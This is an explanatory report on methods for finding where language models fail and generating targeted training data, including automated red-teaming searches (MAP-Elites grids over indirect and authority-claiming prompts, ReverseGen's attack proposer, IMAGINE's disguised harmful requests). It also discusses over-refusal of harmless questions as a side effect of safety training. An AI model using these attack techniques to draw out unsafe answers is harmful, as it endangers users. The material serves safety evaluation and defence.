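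The failure rate on fresh examples will usually be lower than the first one, since the staff chose the cluster for its unusually high rate. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) gives an example from an audit of Claude Haiku 4.5 on long documents. The model's error rate was 36 percentage points lower on questions with one particular property than on the others. If that property had been the only one examined, the probability of a difference that large arising by chance would have been 0.008. After correction for all 34 properties examined, it was 0.28, and on fresh questions the difference shrank to 5 points.

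Small samples also miss real differences. In simulations with 55 to 80 questions for the search and about as many for confirmation, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a true 15-point difference less than a tenth of the time. A cluster that fails confirmation on so few questions may still be weak. Their procedure sets its threshold by shuffling which questions have a property and seeing how large a difference chance alone produces. However, a standard test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction found the same patterns with fewer false positives, so the company doesn't need a more elaborate method.

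Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, checked whether EvalTree's findings hold on fresh questions. They built trees for five recent models using 1,500 questions from each of four public tests, then scored the flagged groups on another 1,500. The flagged groups were still weak on a set of hard reasoning tasks, where the models scored 4 to 22 points lower on new questions from those groups than they did overall. On tests of reading comprehension and social bias, scores on the flagged groups ranged from 5 points below the overall score to 2 points above it, so those groups would be a poor basis for retraining. The ranking of groups by severity also often changed. That change in ranking probably makes EvalTree look worse than it is, because Chen and colleagues treated its list of groups as ranked by severity, but EvalTree lists groups in the order it reaches them.

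A confirmed difference can still come from how the answers were marked. Zeng and colleagues ran EvalTree on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and found a group of requests about sensitive communication in which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. About 20% of the requests in the group were toxic, compared with 5% overall. Voters on these requests preferred a toxic answer to a non-toxic one 87% of the time. GPT-4 ranked low because it refused, and retraining it on that group would have made it worse. The staff should read a good sample of a cluster's failures before they generate training data from it.

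### What the targeting gained

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the weaknesses EvalTree finds are useful for retraining. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, correctly answered 48.7% of the questions in MATH, a collection of competition problems. EvalTree found nine weaknesses, and GPT-4o mini wrote 128 new problems, with solutions, to target them. After fine-tuning on these problems, the model's accuracy rose to 52.4%, averaged over five runs. This gain of 3.7 points was 2.5 times the gain from 128 problems written to a general description of mathematics, and slightly larger than the gain from problems taken directly from the data that EvalTree had analysed. In the same experiment on data-science programming, another model's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.9%.

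This is good evidence that targeting helps in mathematics, but safety training may not work the same way. Training on dangerous mixtures can make a model refuse harmless questions, a side effect that practice at geometry doesn't have. The small model also failed about half of the problems, which made its weaknesses easy to find, while the assistant fails 2% of the time. The researchers measured accuracy on the whole test, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the nine weak areas.

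### When the groups are wrong

Embeddings mostly reflect a question's subject, so grouping questions by embedding can miss failures unrelated to subject. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 questions are in Polish and the assistant fails 30 of them (10%). If they are spread evenly over the 50 topics, each topic has six Polish questions and, on average, fewer than one of these failures. No topic stands out, even though the Polish questions account for 15% of all failures. Failures that depend on wording can be missed in the same way. Zhou and colleagues found that some requests got a safe answer in one form and an unsafe one in another.

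The staff can guard against this by listing simple properties that might matter, such as a question's language, its length, or whether the user has already done the dangerous thing, and testing each property as if it were a cluster. Repantis and colleagues did this with 160 questions that all asked for a code hidden in a set of tables. The error rate was 65% when finding a project's code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. Sorting by topic would have missed this difference because all the questions had the same topic. They insist that auditors settle the list before looking at the errors, since a property chosen to fit the errors will appear to explain them.

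Failures can also have similar answers rather than similar questions. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes simple filters that detect recurring mistakes in a model's output. When a small Qwen model wrote a specialised kind of code, three filters caught 51.7% of its errors, and one that looked for three non-existent commands caught 35%. Embedding the answers is less reliable. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) tested four embedding models and found that an answer's closeness to known safe answers was either a weak sign that it was safe or a sign that it was unsafe. Simple features of style predicted safety better.

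The company could also form the groups from the results themselves. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) grouped 1,253 difficult tasks mainly by which of 18 models had failed them. This left only 3% of the tasks outside any cluster, compared with 45% for grouping by meaning alone, and most of the clusters mixed tasks from different subject areas. Leaving fewer tasks out doesn't prove that the clusters are more useful, though, and Saban had to fill in many missing results with averages. The company could try a rough version by running its questions on several other models and on earlier versions of the assistant.

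Chen and colleagues' method, TIDE, can work with a single model. A language model suggests several ways to split the questions, such as by topic, complexity or type of reasoning. TIDE keeps the split that makes the results within each group most alike, then splits each group the same way. The ranking of TIDE's weak groups was similar on fresh questions, with correlations of 0.70 to 1.00. When Chen and colleagues chose at random from the same suggested splits, the accuracy gap between the weak groups and the whole test fell from 13.6 points to 1.5, so most of the benefit came from using the results to choose the splits.

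TIDE would need some adjustment for the company's data. It favours groups of similar size, so it would penalise a split that separated 200 questions from the other 9,800. When it compares several models, it ignores groups on which they all fail equally, because these failures aren't specific to one model. The company still has to fix these failures, since the advice is just as dangerous if every other assistant gives it too.

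Even with the right kind of group, its size matters. Here are three clusters that might contain the same problem, compared with the overall failure rate of 2%:

| Cluster | Questions | Failures | Failure rate | Probability of this many failures or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Household chemicals | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | about 15% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0.75% |
| Bleach with one brand of descaler | 10 | 2 | 20% | 1.6% |

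In the broadest cluster, good answers about storing paint and removing stains make the failures harder to notice. Training data for the whole cluster would mostly cover things the assistant already does well. The narrowest cluster has the highest failure rate but the fewest questions from which to estimate how common the problem is. If the staff split all 10,000 questions into 1,000 groups of ten, about 16 groups would contain two or more failures by chance alone. Looking at several levels of a tree helps, but each extra level adds tests to correct for.

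### Marking the edge of a region

Once the staff have a promising cluster, they need to decide what belongs in it. For example, a cluster on mixing cleaning products could include or exclude a question about keeping bleach and toilet cleaner in the same cupboard. Having a person judge all 10,000 questions would be slow, and a random sample of 250 would include only about five on that topic.

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) applies active learning to this problem. A person first marks a few examples as inside or outside the group, and a small classifier learns from these labels. A program then finds the examples the classifier is least certain about, the person labels those, and the cycle repeats. The person therefore labels borderline cases like the cupboard question instead of thousands of questions that are obviously about something else.

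They tested this on a public collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, using representations from inside Llama 3.1 8B instead of ordinary embeddings. Choosing the most uncertain examples worked better than choosing at random or for variety, and gave competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available membership labels. The best classifier reached 85.8% accuracy on a group of comments defined by the reaction "disagree", using 250 of 12,504 labels. Another reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels and needed much less tuning.

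Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how large the group is. If a fifth of the comments belonged to it, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 80%. Zhang and colleagues also looked for groups that people had already defined, which is easier than discovering an unknown weakness. A few hundred labels were enough for comments about women or Christians, which tend to share vocabulary, while accuracy on some groups based on reactions barely improved with fewer than 1,000. Questions about mixing cleaning products should be among the easier groups to find, but a group such as "questions in which the user has already made the mistake" would probably need many more labels.

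### Confident errors

With limited time, the staff might start with the failures in which the assistant expresses no doubt. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) studied errors of this kind, which researchers call unknown unknowns, in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*. They counted a wrong label as an unknown unknown if the model's confidence in it was at least 0.65, and called a cluster of such errors a "blind spot".

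Lippmann and colleagues fine-tuned two models, BERT and the much larger Llama 2 7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same, and whether a passage answers a question. They then used software to change words or letters in validation texts without changing the meaning, which exposed further errors that the models made with confidence. For each error, a crowdworker or GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a hypothesis about the cause, for example that the model handles "sad" but not the rarer word "dejected", and proposed a different pattern that might cause similar errors, to reach blind spots that the data had not yet exposed. The crowdworkers and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote new labelled examples from both kinds of hypothesis. Lippmann and colleagues added these to the training sets, enlarging them by 2%, and retrained the models.

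Training on examples written by GPT-3.5 Turbo cut confident errors on altered test texts by an average of 23.4%, and training on examples written by people cut them by 21.7%. Training on the original errors with corrected labels, with the same limit on added data, cut them by only 8.9% for BERT and 7.1% for Llama. Models trained on the new examples stayed within one percentage point of their original accuracy on unaltered texts. On the sentence-comparison task, examples written by people worked better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, reducing BERT's confident errors by 35% compared with 8%, and Llama's by 52% compared with 47%. One crowdworker noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible verse. But several misunderstood the question-answering task, and in one setting their examples increased BERT's confident errors by 5%. The human study cost $1,072, and the model-written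 data cost $46.

A model can make fewer confident errors and still make almost as many errors overall. In the most successful case, BERT's confident errors on the sentence-comparison task fell from 952 to 418, but its accuracy on the altered sentences rose only from 9.8% to 13.0%. Its lower confidence is some improvement, since an assistant that gives wrong advice about a drain cleaner is safer if it admits doubt, but many users would still follow the advice.

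The researchers also created blind spots in a simpler model by removing film reviews with certain positive or negative words from its training data. They described the gaps by hand, had a language model write reviews that fit the descriptions, and retrained the simpler model with them. Confident errors fell by 74% to 81%. However, they also fell by 55% in a model with nothing removed, so much of the benefit may have come from the extra examples rather than from filling the gaps. Because the researchers already knew what was missing, the experiment only tested whether they could repair blind spots, not whether they could find them.

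An assistant's written answer doesn't come with a single confidence score, so the staff would have to judge from the wording whether it expresses doubt. Testing hypotheses is easier to adapt to an assistant. After reading the ten failures about cleaning products, someone might suspect that the assistant fails when users name a brand instead of an ingredient. The staff can then compare failure rates on new questions with and without brand names. If the hypothesis is about something no user has asked about yet, they will have to write the questions themselves or generate them with a search tool such as *ProbeLLM* (2026).

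## Searching for failures before users meet them

The company's 10,000 questions cover only what people have asked. If a new drain cleaner goes on sale next month and the assistant gives dangerous advice about it, grouping the old questions won't reveal the problem. In a proactive search, a program writes or selects new questions, runs them on the target model, and uses the results to decide what to ask next.

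### What collected results leave out

Public test sets have gaps too. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) looked for them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each roughly matching a concept. They ran ten common tests through Llama 3.1 8B and measured how active each concept was. A few concepts, such as English football, dominated, while most had little coverage. Another 314 (about 1%) were missing, including legal concepts and some about the assistant's own instructions. Many of the low-coverage concepts are harmless gaps, since an arithmetic test doesn't need to cover football. The method also can't detect a gap in a concept that the autoencoder never learned.

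Security tests have more gaps. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks on language models into 24 combinations of target and technique, and finds that six public benchmarks leave at least 18 of them without a standard test. Three major benchmarks have no combination in common, so a good result on one doesn't show that a model can resist the attacks covered by the others.

A question that is already in the collection can also hide a failure, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave two small open models 5,694 prompts from a safety test, first five times each and then 150 times each. Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe answers about 7.5% of the time in both runs, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. Of the prompts that had produced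 no failure in five attempts, 16.0% produced one in 150. For Gemma 3n E4B the figure was 3.8%. If a prompt fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *N* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

When *p* is 1%, five attempts expose the failure about 5% of the time and 150 attempts about 78% of the time.

The judge's false alarms add up in the same way. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 has a 14% chance of flagging at least one of 150 safe answers. One of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and found that about a fifth of those the judge had marked as failures were acceptable, so some of the hidden failures are probably not real.

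The hidden failures tended to be close in meaning to known ones. Broadwater and Broadwater ranked the apparently safe prompts by their average similarity to the five nearest known failures. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth would, and for Gemma 1.7 times as many. Part of this effect could come from the judge repeating a mistake on similar prompts. Most search programs depend on hidden failures being similar to known ones.

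### Dividing the budget

Searching near known failures is called exploitation, and searching elsewhere is called exploration. A search that only exploits would give the staff hundreds of versions of the question about bleach and ammonia. A search that only explores would mostly try questions the assistant answers well, and would rarely find enough failures on one subject to show a pattern.

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues presented what they believed was the first algorithm for finding a classifier's confident errors with a limited number of human labels. It groups inputs that have similar features and confidence scores, then samples from each group and returns to those where it finds errors. Every error found leaves one fewer in its group, so the algorithm gives more weight to recent results.

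The method assumes that errors cluster and that the recorded features can distinguish the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats, which then labels white dogs as cats. A search can find that cluster of errors if the recorded features include colour. Without that information, they point out, no algorithm would do better than a blind search. If the company's search compared questions only by topic, it would be little better than a blind search at finding the failures in Polish.

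*ProbeLLM* applies the same idea to language models and has two ways of writing a new question. To explore, it groups earlier questions by embedding, shows a language model a typical question from each group, and asks for one on a different topic. To exploit, it changes details of an earlier question, such as a name. It uses only questions with checkable answers, and the question-writing model can search the web and run code to establish them. To decide which earlier question *v* to build on next, it calculates

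$$\text{score}(v)=\frac{E(v)}{N(v)}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}.$$

*N*(*v*) is the number of questions already built from *v*, *E*(*v*) is how many of those caused failures, and *N*(*u*) is the total number of questions built in the branch of the search that contains *v*. The first term is the failure rate so far, and the second is a bonus for options the search has rarely tried. The constant β sets the size of the bonus.

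Suppose β is 0.5 and the company's search has tested 100 questions. Of these, 95 came from a question about mixing cleaners and caused 19 failures, while five came from one about garden pesticides and caused none. The scores are 0.31 for cleaners and 0.48 for pesticides, so the search tests pesticides next. After eight more good answers, the score for pesticides falls to 0.30 and the search goes back to cleaners. If it had used failure rates alone, it would have stopped testing pesticides after five questions.

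How much *ProbeLLM* explores depends on the material it starts from. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target, it used 36% of its budget on exploration when it started from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 76% from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The model that writes the questions doesn't change during the search, but other methods train this kind of model to find failures, sometimes alongside the target model.

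A search for failures can become less varied even when a rule forces it to explore. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, tested searches that repeatedly rewrite successful prompts and switch to exploration after five rounds without progress. In every version, the 50 highest-scoring prompts grew more alike in meaning as the search continued.

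Their results also depended on how the search measured similarity. In a preliminary test with ordinary embeddings, 1.7% of the grouped prompts were off their group's topic. In a second version, which compared prompts by whether one implied the other and joined chains of neighbours into one group, 80.6% were. Both versions reached the same median harm score in the full search, 0.80. But 34 of the second version's 70 most harmful ungrouped prompts descended from a single starting prompt, which can't be seen from the score alone.

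### Factual errors: stochastic error ascent

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, developed a search for factual errors called stochastic error ascent, or SEA. (They are not the team behind VeriScore.) SEA needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret. It searches 28.8 million paragraphs from Wikipedia as follows:

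1. It picks 40 paragraphs at random, spread over 13 subject categories.
2. GPT-4o turns each paragraph into 25 multiple-choice questions, some of them rewordings of others, and the target model answers them.
3. If the target model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong (an error rate above 0.5), the paragraph becomes a "source error".
4. SEA retrieves the 50 paragraphs most similar to each source error and picks 40 of the retrieved paragraphs at random for the next round. To save time, it compares page summaries first and then looks at paragraphs only within the closest pages.
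5. It drops a source error if the paragraphs it led to, directly or through later rounds, have an average error rate below 0.5.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out.

For a source error *s* and a candidate paragraph *c*, the similarity in step 4 is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings *f*(*s*) and *f*(*c*):

$$\text{sim}(s,c)=\frac{f(s)\cdot f(c)}{\lVert f(s)\rVert\,\lVert f(c)\rVert}.$$

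The similarity between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The pruning in step 5 limits how long SEA searches from a misleading start. For example, if a model fails 14 of the 25 questions about one railway station but does well on similar stations, SEA stops searching from that station.

Twenty rounds come to 20,000 questions and cost about $29 to $77 per model. When the researchers replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones, the overall error rate barely rose during the search, so following similar paragraphs clearly helped. But similarity is still a rough guide, since a small classifier trained to predict from a paragraph's text whether GPT-4o would fail on it was right at most 68% of the time. After the first round, SEA has no equivalent of the exploration bonus, and its developers acknowledge that the starting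 paragraphs affect what it finds.

They compared SEA with two earlier tools. AutoBencher also builds difficult questions from Wikipedia, but it starts from a given topic. With the same number of questions, the models' average error rate was 0.38 on SEA's questions and 0.30 on AutoBencher's. The other tool, Automated Capability Discovery, has a language model invent tasks from its own knowledge. SEA found 40.7 times as many "errors" on the same budget, but this ratio doesn't measure how many more weaknesses it found, because the errors counted were failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery and source-error paragraphs for SEA. One failed task might represent a whole type of problem, while two source errors might be neighbouring paragraphs about the same football season.

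The quality of the questions is also uncertain. Five students checked 1,000 randomly chosen questions and confirmed every answer against its source paragraph. But when the researchers gave GPT-4o the source text for 1,000 questions it had got wrong, it still answered only 28.6% correctly. Song and colleagues conclude that the model relied on its memory instead of the text. Faulty questions, such as those with two acceptable options, would also lower the score, and a search for errors tends to collect them. The staff should therefore check the questions their assistant failed, since a random sample of all the questions could contain far fewer faulty ones.

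The researchers recommend targeted fine-tuning but did not retrain any model on the errors they found, so their experiments are evidence only about finding errors. The source material also matters. When SEA started without subject categories, it often ended up on baseball, football and railway projects, so the company would do better to search product safety sheets and poison-control guidance.

### Unsafe answers: MAP-Elites

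How someone asks a question, as well as what they ask about, can affect whether a model gives an unsafe answer. MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, searches for failures across several such properties at once. Developers choose the properties and divide each into intervals, which together form a grid. The program takes a stored prompt, alters it, runs it on the target model, and determines which cell the new prompt belongs in. It stores the new prompt if that cell is empty or if the new answer is worse than the one recorded there. Each cell therefore keeps the worst case found so far, and a mild failure in an unusual cell stays in the grid even if other cells contain much worse ones.

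Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, used a grid of 25 by 25, or 625 cells. One axis was how indirectly a prompt makes its request, and the other was how much authority the user claims. A language model placed each prompt on both axes. Two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 1 for ten kinds of harm, and the highest score counted. A cell was failing if its score was above 0.5. The search started from 100 prompts and made 15,000 attempts on each of three models:

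| Target model | Cells filled | Failing cells | Failing share of filled cells | Mean score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 (63%) | 370 | 94% | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 (36%) | 146 | 64% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 (72%) | 0 | 0% | 0.47 |

The headline coverage figure of "up to 63%" is for Llama, although the search filled more of the grid for GPT-5-Mini. Llama failed almost everywhere the search reached, while GPT-OSS had patches of failing cells next to safe ones.

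GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.50, which Munshi and colleagues call a hard ceiling and attribute to strong safety training. The ceiling probably comes from the scoring, which appears to give equal weight to the judges' votes and their stated probabilities, so an answer that neither judge votes unsafe can't score above 0.5. The result still favours GPT-5-Mini, but its average of 0.47 is so close to the threshold that a slightly lower threshold could have changed the map completely.

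The researchers also argue that failures form continuous regions rather than isolated points. The grid is too coarse and sparse to establish this. It can't show changes smaller than a twenty-fifth of an axis, each filled cell has only one prompt, and more than a third of Llama's cells and nearly two thirds of GPT-OSS's are empty. The visible pattern is also mixed. The researchers report abrupt changes at certain levels of claimed authority and say that small changes can flip GPT-OSS between safe and unsafe answers. Llama's map looks continuous mainly because Llama fails in nearly every filled cell.

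Neighbouring cells may also contain requests about unrelated harms, since subject is not one of the axes. The failing areas are therefore not weak regions in the sense of groups of inputs with related meanings. The company might learn from them that its assistant gives in to users who claim to be professionals, but not which chemicals it gets wrong.

Some of the maps also changed a lot when the researchers repeated the search. They tested five more models three times each, with a limit of 3,000 attempts. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of failing cells was stable, averaging 95 with a standard deviation of 1.7. For Mistral Large 3, it averaged 146 with a standard deviation of 77, so a single map of that model could be misleading.

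Munshi and colleagues also argue that no continuous filter on a model's input can remove a sufficiently severe failing region without also disturbing safe requests. Their formula gives a minimum harm score that must remain after filtering. None of the three filters they tested brought scores below that minimum, but they could hardly have done so, because harm scores can't be negative and the minimum often is. With their own estimates, it falls below zero for any prompt more than 0.006 from the nearest safe one, and a cell is 0.04 wide. After one of the filters, which rewrites prompts, only 27% of Llama's failing cells still contained a failure.

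### Coverage, empty cells and real use

On a large grid, MAP-Elites finds failures in more cells than simpler methods do. With the same budget on Llama, it produced failures in 370 cells, compared with 291 for PAIR, in which an attacker keeps refining a prompt, and 30 for random prompts. On a small grid, the advantage can disappear. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) used a grid of 25 cells to attack a model that scores the steps of mathematical solutions. MAP-Elites found failures in 40% of the cells, while random changes and a systematic test of the whole grid each found them in 48%. If the company's grid has only a few dozen cells, the staff can test them all.

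High coverage doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures are. Shihab and Afrin showed this on an artificial grid of 576 cells whose severity they set themselves. After a search had covered 96% of the cells and they had made those cells nearly harmless, the worst remaining cell was still 62% as severe as the worst cell at the start. At 99.8% coverage, it was 15% as severe. They recommend separately counting the cells a search has visited, those where it found a failure, and those that a later test shows to be repaired.

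A cell may be empty only because the search never produced a prompt that fit it. A cell with a safe answer isn't necessarily safe either, since a different prompt, or the same prompt on its hundredth attempt, could get an unsafe one. In Mitra's search, which filled 36 of 216 cells, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never clearly complied with an attack, but Mitra warned that a larger budget might have changed that.

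Proactive search can find a failure before anyone is hurt by it. The staff could question the assistant about the new drain cleaner on the day its safety sheet appears, instead of waiting for a complaint. But they can't learn from the search how often users will meet the failure. SEA's error rate of 0.38 and Llama's 94% were both measured on inputs that a program selected because they were likely to cause failures.

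To estimate the effect on users, the staff need to know how often real questions fall in the region and how often the assistant fails on those. Suppose three in every 10,000 user questions are about drain cleaners and the assistant fails 20% of them. That is less than one failure per 10,000 questions, so a test of that size could easily miss the problem. But if users ask a million questions a month, there would be about 60 failures a month. Past traffic is a much poorer guide to deliberate attacks, because someone who finds an attack that works can repeat it and share it.

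## Generating training inputs around the failures

The staff have ten failed questions about mixing cleaning products, and perhaps a few dozen more from their search. That is too few to train on, because the assistant could learn the right answer to each one without learning which products react. The staff need several hundred new questions. They can reword the failed ones, write new ones from a description of the weakness, train a model to find more, or look for gaps in the range of meanings their questions cover and write questions to fill them.

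### Rewording failures or describing them

Rewording a failed example takes the least effort but adds little. Yuan and Qian (*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, 2026) point out that a language model asked to vary one failed example tends to change only the wording and keep the same names, structure and reasoning. Fifty versions of the question about bleach and ammonia would still cover only bleach and ammonia. A few rewordings are worth including because a model can answer one version of a question and refuse another. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) measures this by testing groups of paraphrases instead of single prompts.

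Yuan and Qian's own system, Forge, first looks for what several failures have in common. In one of their tests, an AI agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five and missed a sixth because it read only the first page of results. It later accepted only two of ten payment requests on Venmo for the same reason. Forge grouped both failures under one description, that the agent mistakes the first page for the complete list. A language model then wrote new tasks from such descriptions, using a real failure as an example.

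For each description, Forge generates four kinds of variant. For the assistant's failures, they might look like this:

| Variant | What it tests | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | The same requirement with new details | Bleach and vinegar | Dangerous |
| Negative | A case where the correction shouldn't apply | Baking soda and water | Safe |
| Boundary | One changed detail that reverses the answer | Bleach and cold water | Safe |
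| Stress | The same requirement among distractions | Bleach and ammonia, in a long message about a stained bath | Dangerous |

The negative and boundary variants guard against over-refusal.

Forge mainly uses its examples to improve a model's written instructions, not to retrain the model. Improving the instructions with the original data gave an average score of 64.2% across eight benchmarks. Adding examples generated from randomly chosen training items lowered the average to 62.4%. Generating examples from failure descriptions instead raised it to 68.2%, and using the four variants raised it to 72.2%. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives one reason untargeted examples can help so little: unguided generation produces too many examples of skills the model already has.

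Yuan and Qian also retrained a model by reinforcement learning, with and without Forge's examples, for the same number of steps. Adding these examples raised the score from 57% to 65% on questions that require several sources, from 69% to 73% on labelling financial figures, and from 43% to 51% on legal judgments. They didn't retrain a model on untargeted synthetic examples, so part of these gains may have come simply from having more data.

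A more precise description of a weakness can make the training data more useful. EvalTree describes the ability that a whole question requires. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from individual marking criteria, such as whether a legal answer cites the controlling statute, and groups the criteria that the model often fails. A language model then writes 40 prompts for each weak group, using the group's description, some examples, and descriptions of neighbouring groups to avoid. With about 1,000 training examples per method, CRAFT's data gave better average results than EvalTree's or untargeted data for all four models in finance and three of the four in law. For the assistant, "doesn't check whether the ingredients react" would be a better starting point than "questions about cleaning products".

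### Training a proposer: ReverseGen

A trained proposer can find failures that nobody has described yet. ReverseGen, the method of Li and colleagues, first trains the proposer to take three instructions from a small starting set and write another of the same kind. The proposer then goes through the rounds of writing, testing and DPO described earlier. Before each test, a program removes instructions that mean nearly the same as others, and GPT-4o mini removes invalid ones. After the last round, the proposer writes the inputs for retraining the target model.

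The proposer is trained with the same DPO formula as before. The question is replaced by a prompt containing three example instructions, the preferred answer by an instruction that made the target model fail, and the rejected answer by one that it handled well. The frozen copy dates from the start of the current round. The formula doesn't reward variety, so if one trick always worked, the proposer could keep repeating it, and only the removal of near-duplicates would limit this.

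Three rounds made the proposer much more effective. Against Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, the attack success rate rose from 5.4% to 87.8%. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, which has stronger safety training, it rose from 0.5% to 8.5%. However, Li and colleagues measured how much new instructions differed from earlier ones, and this novelty score fell from 35.4 to 2.4 against Llama. The proposer seems to have mostly produced variations on a few instructions that worked.

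To test the inputs as training data, Li and colleagues had Vicuna write safe answers to them with the help of an added safety hint, then fine-tuned Vicuna on the results. They compared this with inputs from a proposer that had learned the task from the starting set but had never learned to seek failures. These are the attack success rates on three test sets:

| Training inputs | HH-RLHF | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | Average |
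|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5.36% | 3.46% | 24% | 10.94% |
| Ordinary synthetic | 2.07% | 0.77% | 6% | 2.95% |
| Failure-seeking | 1.60% | 0.38% | 0% | 0.66% |

Li and colleagues report an average of 2.17% for ordinary inputs, but their three columns average 2.95%. By either figure, ordinary inputs produced more than three quarters of the improvement. Most of the remaining difference comes from MaliciousInstruct, where failures fell from six to none out of only 100 requests. On AdvBench, the difference is two answers out of 520. With a smaller proposer, failure-seeking inputs again did better on those two sets but worse on HH-RLHF, the source of the starting instructions (2.16% compared with 1.41%).

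Vicuna originally complied with almost a quarter of the requests in MaliciousInstruct, so it had many failures that ordinary safety data could correct. Targeting failures may matter more for a model that already handles most requests well, as the company's assistant does, but this experiment doesn't test that.

In Li and colleagues' second experiment, on honesty, an instruction counted as a failure if the target model was unsure of the answer. They asked the model each multiple-choice question ten times and measured how much its answers varied. Following an earlier method called R-Tuning, they added "I am unsure" to the training answers for the most uncertain questions. The calibration score is highest when ranking the model's answers by confidence puts all the correct ones first.

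| Training data | Examples | Calibration score | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human-written | 2,448 | 0.701 | 48.2% |
| Ordinary synthetic | 2,448 | 0.685 | 44.5% |
| Failure-seeking | 2,448 | 0.703 | 44.9% |
| Ordinary synthetic | 10,000 | 0.729 | 46.8% |
| Failure-seeking | 10,000 | 0.763 | 48.0% |

The headline improvement of 8.84% compares a score of 0.763 from 10,000 synthetic examples with 0.701 from 2,448 human-written ones. At equal size, seeking failures raised the score by 0.018 with the smaller set and by 0.034 with the larger one (from 0.729 to 0.763). Roughly quadrupling the data raised it more, by 0.044 for ordinary inputs and 0.060 for failure-seeking ones. Synthetic data has an advantage here because a team can easily make more of it. This kind of score also tends to rise when a model gets more answers right, so part of the 0.034 gain may reflect accuracy rather than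 calibration.

In a third experiment, on school mathematics, the benefit almost disappeared. Accuracy on the standard test was 79.9% before training, 81.4% after training on ordinary synthetic questions and 80.9% after training on failure-seeking ones. On a harder version of the test, training on failure-seeking questions gave a score 0.3 points higher than training on ordinary ones.

### Filling gaps in semantic space

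A model can also fail because its training data barely covers a subject. In *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks*, Jayaraman, Fokoue and colleagues (2026) turned a model's mathematical training examples into embeddings, reduced these to two or three dimensions and counted the examples in each region of the space. The number of examples in a region correlated strongly with the model's accuracy there (0.81). They therefore took two examples from opposite sides of a sparse region, averaged their embeddings and had the model turn the average back into text. A stronger model then developed the resulting fragment into a new problem with a solution.

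Across three models, two tests and three dataset sizes, this method beat generating from randomly chosen examples in 17 of 18 comparisons. In the most striking result, Mistral 7B scored 62% on one test with 500 examples, compared with 35.4% for random generation. That gap is less impressive than it looks, because the model also scored 35.4% before any training, so the random examples apparently had no effect in that run. With 4,500 examples, the gap was only 2.3 points.

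The method suits mathematics better than safety. Averaging two algebra problems can suggest a third that someone can solve, but a question halfway between mixing bleach with ammonia and mixing bleach with water may have no clear answer. A subject can also have few examples because hardly anyone asks about it, or because the model answers questions about it well and nobody needed to add more.

Attackers often hide a harmful request inside an innocent-looking situation, which puts it far in semantic space from the blunt requests in ordinary safety datasets. Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Forewarned is Forearmed*, try to fill that gap in advance with a method called IMAGINE. They first train a model to place harmful requests in varied situations. They then train copies of it one after another, each of which has to write a batch unlike all the earlier batches. Training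 copy *t* lowers the sum

$$\phi\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}L_{\text{con}}^{\,i}+\delta L_{\text{topic}}+\gamma L_{\text{dis}}.$$

The three terms have different jobs:

- *L*<sub>con</sub>, the contrastive term, is the average distance between requests in the new batch minus their average distance from an earlier batch, *i*. Lowering it keeps the new batch together and moves it away from the earlier one.
- *L*<sub>topic</sub> keeps each new request close to the subject of the harmful request behind it. A margin removes the incentive to get closer than a set distance, so the new request doesn't become a copy.
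- *L*<sub>dis</sub> is the distance from plainly harmful requests minus the distance from harmless ones. Lowering it stops the new requests from drifting into harmless territory.

The weights φ, δ and γ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The topic term as printed makes sense only if "cosine" means a distance, because lowering ordinary cosine similarity would push requests off their subject.

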